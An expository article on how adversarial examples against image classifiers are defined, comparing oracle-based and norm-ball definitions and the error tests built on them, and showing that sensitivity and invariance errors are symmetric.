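# Defining adversarial examples against a labeling oracle, and the symmetry of sensitivity and invariance errors

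## Classifiers, correct labels and the small-change definition

An adversarial example is an input built to make a trained machine learning model give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case, in which an image recognition network correctly recognizes a photograph of a panda but labels it a gibbon, with high confidence, after an imperceptible change to its pixels.

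To call the second answer wrong, we need a correct label for the altered picture. Only the original photograph was given a label, "panda." Most research on adversarial examples reuses that label, assuming that a small change cannot turn a panda into something else. This is plainly fine for the panda, but whether it is fine in general depends on how small the change is, how one measures it, and what determines the correct label.

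### The classifier and the oracle

A *classifier* is a function $f$ that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. For images, the input is a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in color), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A 28-by-28 grayscale image of a digit is then a point in a 784-dimensional space, and a digit classifier assigns each point in that space to one of ten classes. Current image classifiers are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers that training tunes on labeled examples. The network computes a score for each class and returns the highest-scoring one. The *decision boundary* is the surface in input space where the classifier's output changes from one class to another.

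Developers estimate how good a classifier is on a *test set*, which is a collection of labeled images kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of those images on which $f$ returns the given label. The test set is a tiny sample of the images $f$ can receive. With 256 gray levels per pixel, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible 784-pixel images, and the test set of the standard digit collection has ten thousand. High test accuracy is good evidence that $f$ correctly labels images resembling the test set, but poor evidence that it correctly labels an image an attacker has constructed.

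Judging $f$ on constructed images requires labels for them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) assumes a *labeling oracle* $O$, a function that gives every possible input its true label. The oracle agrees with the test set's labels, so $O(x) = y$ for a test image $x$ with label $y$. Outside the test set, it may also return $\bot$, meaning no label, for an input that belongs to none of the classes. In image tasks, a panel of people who name what they see in each picture stands in for $O$, though researchers disagree about whether people are the right standard.

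The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) separates the cases with an example in which the task is to tell pandas from wombats. The oracle labels a photograph of a panda "panda" and gives a square of pure noise the no-label answer, because it shows neither animal. Adding a little of the noise to the photograph produces an image outside the distribution that the training photographs came from, but the oracle still labels it "panda" because a person would. The classifier can only return "panda" or "wombat", so it gives even the square of noise one of those labels.

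### Measuring a change

An attacker changes a starting input $x$ into a new input $x^*$. Calling the change small requires a measure of distance between the two. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three widely used distances. The $\ell_0$ distance is the number of pixels that differ. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest difference at any single pixel.

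Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the distance measure. For example, a three-by-three image with a middle column of ink (value 1) and blank pixels elsewhere (value 0) is a crude numeral 1. One attacker darkens the top left corner from 0 to 0.8, which gives the stroke a flag and makes it look more like a 7. Another moves every pixel 0.3 toward gray, so ink drops to 0.7 and blank rises to 0.3. This washes out the picture but leaves the stroke visible.

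| Change to the image | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corner pixel goes from 0 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All nine pixels move by 0.3 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Under $\ell_0$ and $\ell_2$ the flagged numeral is nearer to the original. Under $\ell_\infty$ the washed-out one is nearer, by a wide margin.

The *norm ball* of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is the set of all inputs whose distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$. In the example, an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 contains the washed-out image and excludes the flagged one, while an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.85 does the reverse. A radius is therefore meaningful only for a stated norm and dataset. The dataset matters because a change of the same size can be faint in one kind of picture and obvious in another.

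Three datasets recur throughout this literature. MNIST contains small grayscale images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

### The broad definition and the narrow one

Adversarial examples have been associated with small changes from the beginning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for images they made by searching for the smallest change, measured in $\ell_2$, that would make a network assign a chosen class to an image. With changes that are hard to see, they made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classify photographs of quite different things as "ostrich".

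Some of the same people later dropped it. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, define an adversarial example as an input "intentionally designed by an attacker to fool the model into producing an incorrect output". Tramèr and colleagues write the condition as

$$f(x^*) \neq O(x^*).$$

Neither version mentions a distance or a starting image. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written form of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) counts as an adversarial example a photograph he took with his phone of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material". The photograph meets the broad definition because he was looking for a strange setting that would fool the model. He also says that the field has no agreed definition, and that he feels somewhat entitled to push for this one because he coined the term.

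In practice the narrow version won. It asks for a test image $x$ that $f$ classifies correctly, and it counts $x^*$ as an adversarial example if $x^*$ lies in the norm ball around $x$ and

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x).$$

Researchers have written this condition in several slightly different ways, and the differences matter, but nearly all of them include the small change. Papers still introduce the subject this way. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, opens with a panda and a "well-crafted, small perturbation".

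The time and money needed for human labeling explain most of this. The broad condition contains $O(x^*)$, so each candidate image needs a new label from the oracle, and Goodfellow points out that having people label every attack image is slow and expensive. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied its attack by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, which produces too many results for people to check one by one. The narrow condition needs only two outputs of $f$ and a subtraction, which a computer can do unattended.

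This is possible because the label of $x$ stands in for the label of every input nearby. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues described training on altered images as replacing the human labeler with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". In his lecture, Goodfellow calls the norm ball a toy game that is useful for basic research but irrelevant to most real attackers, who have no reason to stay inside it. He also says that ideally one would test the classifier on every possible input, and that the ball is an easy way to get labels for some of them. On this view, $\varepsilon$ should be as large as it can be without changing the class, though it is often misread as a limit meant to keep changes invisible.

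### Scoring, training and proving

From the narrow definition follows the standard score. *Norm-bounded robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which $f$ gives the original test label throughout the norm ball:

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x^*) = y \ \text{ for every } x^* \text{ with } \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon \,\big].$$

If the classifier fails anywhere in the ball, the test image counts as an error. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the score is ordinary accuracy, and it cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows. The formula uses the oracle only for $y$, the label of the unaltered image.

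Nobody can check every point of a ball in 784 dimensions, so the true score has to be estimated with upper and lower bounds. An attack algorithm searches the ball for a failure. Any failure it finds is real, but it may miss others, so attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, as *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for comparing defenses, explains. That bound can be far too high. Defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks that succeeded against it every time.

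*Adversarial training* builds the search into the learning process. At each step an algorithm looks inside the ball around a training image for the change that most increases the network's loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong answer), and the training procedure then adjusts the network to give the altered image the original label. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimization wrapped around a maximization, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and $L$ for the loss:

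$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Their best MNIST network kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. Earlier versions had used a fast one-step attack in the inner search, and Goodfellow and Papernot report that the resulting networks usually failed against slower, multi-step attacks.

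*Certification* replaces the search with a proof that the output of $f$ is constant throughout a set around $x$, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines a new classifier that runs $f$ on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent class. The class frequencies are then used to compute an $\ell_2$ radius within which the new classifier's output cannot change. This proof depends only on the classifier and does not use the oracle.

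### The assumption that joins the definitions

The narrow definition is a fair substitute for the broad one under one condition, the *label-preservation assumption*: every input in the norm ball around $x$ has the same oracle label as $x$. If it holds, $O(x^*) = O(x) = y$ for each $x^*$ in the ball, so $f(x^*) \neq y$ exactly when $f(x^*) \neq O(x^*)$, and the two definitions identify the same failures inside the ball.

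Szegedy and colleagues write at the start of their paper that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image", but a few pages later they say only that imperceptibly tiny changes do not normally change it. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the best argument for assuming that small changes preserve the category. A digital image often stores each pixel in 8 bits and discards anything finer, so a classifier should not react to a change below that precision. The assumption is hard to dispute at the scale of their panda attack, which used $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the size of the smallest bit.

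On MNIST they used 0.25, which needed a different argument. They reasoned that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so a classifier ought to cope with a shift of a quarter of the range in either direction, and that people read such images without difficulty. The last point is a claim about what people see in these altered digits. It may well be true of most of them, but it doesn't follow from how a camera stores a picture, as the earlier argument did.

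In his lecture, Goodfellow lists the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s. Under $\ell_2$, the closest pair is a 4 and a 9 at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8, so an $\ell_2$ ball large enough to contain the noisy 4 is also large enough to reach from one class to another. Under $\ell_\infty$, the closest pair is again a 4 and a 9, but they are 0.76 apart, well above the noise limit of 0.3. Goodfellow takes this as a reason to prefer $\ell_\infty$.

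That 4 and that 9 are 0.76 apart, so the image halfway between them is 0.38 from each. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a radius that some published MNIST defenses have used, this image lies in both balls. The oracle cannot label it both a 4 and a 9, so the label-preservation assumption is false for at least one of the two digits at that radius, and no classifier can count as robust at both. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the two balls do not overlap, so this contradiction does not arise, but the oracle's label could still change within either ball.

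When the assumption fails, $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$ no longer indicates an error, and the classifier can make two different mistakes. Suppose the starting input is a handwritten 3 that the classifier labels correctly.

- A *sensitivity error* occurs when the classifier's answer changes though the oracle's label does not: an attacker adds a faint speckle to the 3, people still read a 3, and the classifier now answers 8.
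- An *invariance error* occurs when the oracle's label changes though the classifier's answer does not: an attacker redraws part of the 3 so that people read a 5, and the classifier still answers 3.

Tramèr and colleagues produced the second kind from a real MNIST digit by changing 20 pixels, which is within an $\ell_0$ radius that robustness papers typically report. Norm-bounded robust accuracy at that radius counts the answer 3 as correct and 5 as an error.

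## Three tests for whether a changed input fools a classifier

When people read a redrawn digit as a 5 and the classifier answers 3, whether that answer is a mistake depends on what one compares it with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in the literature, all under the name of adversarial examples. Each sets the classifier's answer on the changed input, $f(x^*)$, against another label:

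- *Prediction change* compares it with $f(x)$, the classifier's own answer on the starting input.
- *Corrupted instance* compares it with $O(x)$, the correct label of the starting input.
- *Error region* compares it with $O(x^*)$, the correct label of the changed input.

Each comparison gives a risk, which is the probability that a randomly drawn $x$ has at least one successful $x^*$ in its norm ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$:

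$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{PC}}_\varepsilon(f) &= \Pr_x\big[\text{some } x^* \in B_\varepsilon(x) \text{ has } f(x^*) \neq f(x)\big] \\
\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_\varepsilon(f, O) &= \Pr_x\big[\text{some } x^* \in B_\varepsilon(x) \text{ has } f(x^*) \neq O(x)\big] \\
\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_\varepsilon(f, O) &= \Pr_x\big[\text{some } x^* \in B_\varepsilon(x) \text{ has } f(x^*) \neq O(x^*)\big]
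\end{aligned}
$$

Norm-bounded robust accuracy is one minus the corrupted-instance risk, so most published scores use the corrupted-instance test. The error region is the set of inputs to which $f$ and $O$ give different labels, and the error-region risk is the probability that $x$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of it.

Diochnos and colleagues also define a *robustness* for each test, which is the average distance an attacker has to go from $x$ to reach a failure. Risk, by contrast, is the share of inputs that fail at a fixed distance. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still uses the three-way split and defines all three kinds of robustness.

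### When the tests agree

The three tests are equivalent under two assumptions. If the classifier labels the original input correctly, so that $f(x) = O(x)$, the prediction change and corrupted instance tests compare $f(x^*)$ with the same label. The corrupted instance and error region tests do so under the label-preservation assumption, which is that $O(x^*) = O(x)$ throughout the ball. Both assumptions hold for the panda with its invisible speckle, so all three tests give the same result there.

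*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) quantifies the two assumptions for changes that come from a random process instead of an attacker. Suppose $f$ is right on a share $\alpha$ of the original inputs, its answer changes on a share $\delta$ of them, and the correct label changes on at most a share $\eta$. Then $f$ is right on at least $\alpha - \delta - \eta$ of the changed inputs, because it can be wrong about $x^*$ only if it was already wrong about $x$, its answer changed, or the correct label changed. With 95% accuracy, 3% changed answers and 2% changed labels, the guarantee is 90%. The paper rightly calls this relationship trivial, but a prediction-change score supplies only $\delta$, so $\alpha$ and $\eta$ have to be obtained separately.

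### Five ways a change can turn out

Suppose $x$ is a handwritten 3 that $f$ classifies correctly. After an attacker changes $x$, there are five possible cases for the two labels. The last three columns show whether the attack succeeds under each test.

| What changed | $O(x^*)$ | $f(x^*)$ | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither label | 3 | 3 | no | no | no |
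| Only the classifier's answer | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Only the oracle's label | 5 | 3 | no | no | yes |
| Both, to the same label | 5 | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Both, to different labels | 5 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |

The error-region column correctly shows in every row whether $f$ is wrong about the changed picture, because that is what the error-region test checks. By that standard, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance columns, which are identical because $f$ classified the original picture correctly, are wrong in two rows. When people read a 5 and the classifier still answers 3, both tests miss the error. When people read a 5 and the classifier also answers 5, both tests count a failure even though the classifier agrees with people. They get the bottom row right only because they count any answer other than 3 as a failure.

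The corrupted-instance test is appropriate when the aim is to find the true label of the original input from a corrupted version, which is the setting Diochnos and colleagues describe. Suppose a customer writes a 3 on a bank form, and a scratch on the scanner makes it look like a 5. The bank wants to know what the customer wrote, so 5 is the wrong answer even if everyone who sees the scan reads a 5. $O(x)$ is therefore the right comparison for a classifier that has to recover the original, but not for one that has to label what is in the picture.

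The oracle's no-label answer complicates the error-region test. If an attacker turns the 3 into a scribble, $O(x^*) = \bot$, and a classifier that can only output digits is wrong whatever it outputs. Every such classifier then fails at every $x$ whose ball contains a scribble. In *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know about the models they attack, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) accept the no-label value as a true label. They define an adversarial example as an input crafted to make a model give an incorrect output, so the scribble qualifies. They call one made from a benign starting input a "grounded adversarial example". Petersen and Zech exclude the scribble by requiring $x$ and $x^*$ to belong to the same class, which cannot be the no-label class.

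### When the classifier starts out wrong

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests can disagree when $f$ misclassifies $x$. Suppose $x$ is a 3 that the classifier labels 8. If the attacker does nothing, so that $x^* = x$, the prediction-change test finds no failure because the label is still 8, but the other two tests find one because 8 is wrong. If a faint speckle happens to change the classifier's answer to 3, only the prediction-change test counts this correction as a successful attack.

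At $\varepsilon = 0$, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both equal the ordinary error rate, but the prediction-change risk is zero for every classifier, including one that is always wrong. A classifier that gives every input the same label has zero prediction-change risk at any radius.

Researchers who define adversarial examples for single inputs have to decide how to treat starting inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires that the change preserve the true label and that the classifier be wrong afterwards, so for these inputs even a zero change counts as adversarial. Petersen and Zech require the classifier to be correct at the start, so errors on these inputs count only toward the ordinary error rate. Either choice is workable, but readers need to know which one was used before they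 can compare the resulting scores.

### Exact and constant in the ball

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two of these risks. They call the error-region risk "exact in the ball", and $f$ avoids it only if it agrees with $O$ at every point of the ball. They call the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball", and $f$ avoids it only if it gives the label $O(x)$ at every point of the ball, which makes it constant there.

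They show the difference with the parity function. The inputs are strings of $n$ bits, and the distance between two inputs is the number of bits that differ. The oracle checks some of the positions and answers "odd" or "even" according to how many hold a 1. If it checks all four bits of 1011, it answers "odd", and flipping any one bit makes the correct answer "even".

A perfect classifier, $f = O$, has an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0 at every radius because it is never wrong. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1 once the attacker may flip one bit, because every input has a neighbor with the opposite label and $f$ correctly changes its answer there. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) adds that a constant function has a lower constant-in-the-ball risk. On uniformly random inputs, a classifier that always answers "odd" is right half the time and never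 changes its answer, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1/2. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is 1 because every input is either even, and so already misclassified, or one flip away from an even input.

| Classifier, with one flip allowed | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect parity function | 1 | 0 |
| Always "odd" | 1/2 | 1 |

So a classifier that has learned nothing does better on the constant-in-the-ball test than one that has learned the task perfectly, and worse on the exact-in-the-ball test.

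Parity is an extreme case, because a single flip always changes the label. But Gourdeau proves that the same thing happens with a much less extreme family, the *monotone conjunctions*, which output yes only when every feature on some list is present. Suppose the list has three features and the inputs are uniformly random. One flip can change the output if all three features are present (probability 1/8) or exactly one is missing (3/8), so the perfect classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1/2. A classifier that always outputs no has a risk of only 1/8, the probability that the correct label is yes. When the radius covers the whole space, a constant function minimizes the constant-in-the-ball risk, while the oracle itself minimizes the exact-in-the-ball risk.

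The constant-in-the-ball risk can also be lower than the exact-in-the-ball risk, so neither bounds the other. If the oracle's label changes inside a ball where $f$ stays constant, the first can be 0 while the second is positive.

### What the exact test costs

Despite these drawbacks, Gourdeau finds that the constant-in-the-ball test is by far the more common one. The main reason is again the difficulty of labeling new inputs, since this test needs only the label that comes with $x$. It also works when identical inputs can carry different labels, in which case no function $O$ exists.

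Learning theorists model each extra label that the exact test needs as a *membership query*, in which the learner picks an input and receives its correct label. There are 166,751 strings within three flips of a single 100-bit input, and the test needs a label for each of them unless we make some further assumption about $O$. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that for inputs with real-valued coordinates, the ball contains infinitely many points, so no finite number of queries would be enough without some knowledge of the shape of $f$ and $O$, such as a wide margin between classes.

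However, confirming that a particular $x^*$ is an error requires only one label. We need labels for the whole ball only to claim that it contains no errors.

Diochnos and colleagues address this difficulty by separating what risk means from how it is computed. They define risk as error-region risk and allow that the other two may serve as approximations when the oracle is unavailable. This seems right, because it lets us study how good the approximations are.

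### How bad the approximation can be

Monotone conjunctions are simple enough to calculate this exactly. Diochnos and colleagues let both $O$ and $f$ be conjunctions over $n$ features, with uniformly random inputs. They prove that the prediction-change robustness of $f$ is half the length of its list, plus a negligible term, and that its corrupted-instance robustness is also proportional to that length. The error-region robustness depends on whichever list is shorter, the classifier's or the oracle's. (If the two lists are identical it is infinite, as there is no error to reach.)

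To see what this does to a learned classifier, they ran FIND-S, a textbook algorithm that starts with every feature on its list and removes any that is missing from a "yes" example. They used 100 features and 7,232 random training examples, and averaged over 500 runs for each length of the oracle's list. When that list has 20 features, the oracle labels only about one in a million random inputs "yes". The training examples almost never include such an input, so the algorithm keeps all 100 features. The resulting classifier labels almost every input "no", as does the oracle, so the error rate is below 0.01%.

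This classifier looks very robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests. About 50 of the 100 features are missing from a typical input, and an attacker has to switch on all of them before $f$ outputs yes. But only about 10 of the oracle's 20 features are missing. Once the attacker switches on those 10, the correct answer is yes and the classifier still outputs no. The real distance to an error is about 10 flips, and the two tests overstate it fivefold because they miss invariance errors.

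The same paper proves a limit that applies to every classifier and every oracle on uniformly random $n$-bit inputs. If $f$ is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker who may flip about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can raise the error-region risk to 50%. For $n = 10{,}000$, that is 117 bits, a little over 1% of the input. The constant 1.17 holds for large $n$, though direct calculations at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits give about the same figure. The constant proven for all $n$ is 1.52.

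An error region containing 1% of all bit strings grows when we add every string within $r$ flips of it. By a classical theorem, the sets that grow most slowly are balls, such as the set of all strings with few 1s. The number of 1s in a random string of 10,000 bits averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, and the 1% of strings with the fewest 1s have at most about 4,883. Half of all strings have 5,000 or fewer, and an attacker can bring any of these down to 4,883 with at most 117 flips. An error region of the same size but any other shape is at least as easy to reach.

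Higher accuracy helps surprisingly little. By the same formula, a classifier that errs on one input in a million reaches 50% risk after about 238 flips, only twice as many. A perfect classifier has no error region to expand, so its risk stays at zero.

The other two tests have no such limit. Suppose the correct answer is yes on 1% of inputs and $f$ always answers no. Its prediction-change risk is 0 and its corrupted-instance risk is 1%, no matter how many bits the attacker may flip. Yet the attacker can turn at least half of all inputs into ones where $f$ is wrong by flipping 117 bits or fewer.

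It is unclear how far this applies to images. Diochnos and colleagues caution that their bound, like the others proven at the time, covers only particular distributions, which images do not follow. The bound also shows only that a damaging change exists, and finding one might take an attacker an impractical amount of computing.

### The claimed conflict between robustness and accuracy

The choice of test also bears on a well-known claim that a classifier cannot be both as accurate and as robust as possible. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) bases a successful training method on such a trade-off. It splits a classifier's robust error into natural error, which is its ordinary mistakes, and boundary error, which comes from inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. An accurate classifier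 must put a decision boundary wherever two classes meet, so any data close to that boundary add to the boundary error, even if the oracle's label changes at exactly the same place. For example, the perfect parity function has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, had already argued that the inherent conflict is an illusion, which arises from an inexact definition. If two nearby inputs have different correct labels, a classifier must change its answer between them to be right about both, and the usual definition penalizes it for doing so. Their own definition counts a change within the norm ball as adversarial only if

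$$f(x) = O(x), \qquad O(x^*) = O(x), \qquad f(x^*) \neq O(x).$$

For a changed input to count as fooling the classifier, the classifier must be right on the original input, the oracle's label must stay the same, and the classifier must be wrong on the changed input. The paper's main theorem concerns a training objective that adds the adversarial risk, multiplied by some weight, to the ordinary error. It assumes the oracle is *Bayes optimal*, meaning that it always picks the most probable label and so has the lowest possible error. Every classifier that minimizes the combined objective is then Bayes optimal too, whatever the weight. The two terms don't conflict because the oracle itself has the lowest possible ordinary error and, under this definition, zero adversarial risk.

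Under the usual definition, the result holds only if some Bayes optimal classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball around almost every input. This margin condition is the label-preservation assumption again. Suggala and colleagues prove that if no such classifier exists, putting enough weight on robustness reduces accuracy. Their example has points in two squares, each a distance of 1 from the line midway between them, and labels noisy enough that the best possible error rate is 30%. Robust training under the usual definition keeps the error at 30% up to $\varepsilon = 1$. Beyond that radius, the error can rise if the weight on robustness is large.

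The theorem's condition on the oracle is restrictive. If the people who judge robustness disagree with the most probable labels in the data, minimizing the ordinary error favors the data's labels, minimizing the adversarial risk favors the people's labels, and a trade-off returns. Suggala and colleagues also did not know whether MNIST and CIFAR-10 satisfy the margin condition at commonly used radii, so they could not say how much of the accuracy lost in robust training in practice is due to the definition.

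They also show that training for accuracy alone is not enough to make a classifier robust, even though accuracy and robustness don't conflict here. One of their example classifiers has an error within two percentage points of the best possible but an adversarial risk of at least 95%. It puts a tiny weight on each of a great many irrelevant features. This hardly affects ordinary inputs, but an attacker can shift all of those features slightly in the same direction.

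Another remedy keeps the usual comparison but varies the radius. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) constructs cases in which the classifier with the best robust score differs drastically from the one with the best ordinary accuracy. It proposes a robustness requirement that adapts to the margins in the data, so the radius is smaller where the classes lie close together.

The definition of Suggala and colleagues avoids penalizing a classifier for correctly following a change of label by excluding every $x^*$ whose correct label has changed. It therefore misses the error when an attacker redraws a 3 as a 5 and the classifier still labels it 3. The error-region risk counts that error, and it also doesn't penalize correct changes of label, so the oracle's own risk is zero.

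## Two kinds of error and the sense in which they are symmetric

The error-region test depends only on the changed input $x^*$, so it counts both kinds of error without distinguishing them. To tell a sensitivity error from an invariance error, we also need to know the original input and whether the model's label or the oracle's label changed.

### The two definitions

Let $x$ be an input that the classifier labels correctly, so that $f(x) = O(x)$. A changed input $x^*$ is

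$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{a sensitivity error from } x \text{ if}\quad & f(x^*) \neq f(x) \ \text{ and } \ O(x^*) = O(x), \\
\text{an invariance error from } x \text{ if}\quad & O(x^*) \neq O(x) \ \text{ and } \ f(x^*) = f(x).
\end{aligned}
$$

Swapping $f$ and $O$ turns each line into the other and leaves the condition $f(x) = O(x)$ unchanged. In both cases, the two labels agree at $x$ and exactly one of them changes, so they disagree at $x^*$. Both kinds of error therefore lie in the error region.

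Suppose classifiers A and B both label a photograph "cat", and after a small edit A still answers "cat" while B answers "dog". B has made a sensitivity error if the correct label is still "cat", and A has made an invariance error if it is now "dog". We can't tell which error occurred until we decide whose label counts as correct.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of an invariance error in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They call a change *semantic* if it changes the oracle's label and *nuisance* if it does not. A sensitivity error is then a nuisance change that alters the classifier's answer, and an invariance error is a semantic change that does not. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call the two errors "fickle" and "obstinate", and note that work on language also uses "over-sensitive" and "over-stable".

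### One error, two starting inputs

The exchange shows that the definitions have the same form. In a task with only two classes, the same points also satisfy both definitions.

Call the classes 0 and 1, and take any $x^*$ in the error region. Since $f$ and $O$ disagree there, one of them gives 0 and the other gives 1. Say $O(x^*) = 0$ and $f(x^*) = 1$ (the opposite case works the same way). A correctly classified starting input belongs to one of the two classes:

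- If $f(x) = O(x) = 0$, then on the way to $x^*$ the oracle's label stays at 0 and the classifier's answer goes from 0 to 1. This is a sensitivity error.
- If $f(x) = O(x) = 1$, then the oracle's label goes from 1 to 0 and the classifier's answer stays at 1. This is an invariance error.

So every point $x^*$ in the error region is a sensitivity error relative to any correctly classified starting point in class $O(x^*)$, and an invariance error relative to any correctly classified starting point in class $f(x^*)$.

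Jacobsen and colleagues express this with two equations for a single $x^*$, reached from different starting inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ by adding changes $\Delta x_1$ and $\Delta x_2$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x^* &= x_1 + \Delta x_1, \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x_1), \quad O(x^*) = O(x_1), \\
x^* &= x_2 + \Delta x_2, \quad f(x^*) = f(x_2), \quad O(x^*) \neq O(x_2).
\end{aligned}
$$

They conclude, only for changes of unlimited size, that the "key difference is the change of reference". The equations also require the classifier to be right about $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose it labels $x_1$ as 1 when the oracle's label is 0. If the classifier's label changes to 0 at $x^*$ while the oracle's label stays 0, the first equation holds even though the classifier is right about $x^*$.

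The smallest example has inputs of two bits. The two bits are equal in all training and test data, so only (0,0) and (1,1) occur. The correct label is the first bit, but the classifier has learned to output the second.

| Input | In the data? | $O$ | $f$ | Reached from (0,0) | Reached from (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | yes | 0 | 0 | | |
| (1,1) | yes | 1 | 1 | | |
| (0,1) | no | 0 | 1 | sensitivity error | invariance error |
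| (1,0) | no | 1 | 0 | invariance error | sensitivity error |

The test error is zero because the bits agree on every test input. The other two inputs make up the error region, and each is one flip away from both test inputs. For example, an attacker can reach the misclassified input (0,1) from either test input. Starting at (0,0), the attacker flips the second bit, which is irrelevant to the true label, and the classifier's answer changes. Starting at (1,1), the attacker flips the first bit, which determines the true label, and the classifier's answer stays the same.

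This classifier has only one fault to fix. If a defender makes it answer with the first bit, all four errors in the table disappear.

### The constant classifier

The argument assumes that the classifier gets at least one input in each class right. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) discusses a classifier that violates this assumption by giving every input the same answer. It has no sensitivity errors because its answer never changes, but its invariance errors are as bad as possible because an attacker can turn a correctly classified input into anything without affecting the answer.

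Suppose a classifier labels every input 1. Its error region is then every input whose correct label is 0. A sensitivity error in this region would require the attacker to start from a 0 that the classifier labels correctly, and there are none, so these errors can only be invariance errors.

The constant classifier isn't a threat in practice because its low accuracy is easy to notice. On ten equally common classes, it would be right 10% of the time. Jacobsen and colleagues use it to argue that the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness is incomplete, and that one has to track accuracy, sensitivity and invariance separately. I think the two-bit classifier, like any example with perfect accuracy, makes this point better because its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

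### More than two classes

With three or more classes, both labels can change and still disagree. Suppose people label an image 5 and the classifier labels it 8. If the attacker started from a 5, this is a sensitivity error, and if the attacker started from an 8, it is an invariance error. If the attacker started from a 3, both labels have changed, so the image fits neither definition and is the mixed case in the last row of the earlier table of five outcomes.

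For ten digits, each point in the error region is a sensitivity error starting from one class, an invariance error starting from another, and a mixed case starting from any of the other eight. For ImageNet's thousand classes, 998 starting classes give a mixed case. Exchanging $f$ and $O$ turns a mixed case into another mixed case, so the symmetry still holds, but sensitivity and invariance errors no longer cover every way to reach a wrong answer.

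### Three versions of the definitions

The published definitions differ mainly in how they treat cases where both labels change. They sort the outcomes of perturbing a correctly classified $x$ as follows.

| What changed | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the classifier's answer | sensitivity | sensitivity | sensitivity |
| Only the oracle's label | invariance | invariance | invariance |
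| Both, to different labels | sensitivity | neither | sensitivity |
| Both, to the same label | neither | neither | sensitivity |

In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues defined a perturbation-based adversarial example, their name for a sensitivity error, by the conditions $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$ and $f(x^*) \neq O(x^*)$. These conditions allow the oracle's label to change too, so they include the mixed case. Their equation for the same error and their informal explanation both require the oracle's label to stay the same, so the paper contains a broad version and a strict one. Together with invariance errors, the broad version covers every way a correctly classified input can become a misclassified one. But the two kinds of error are then no longer exactly symmetric, because the mixed case counts only as a sensitivity error.

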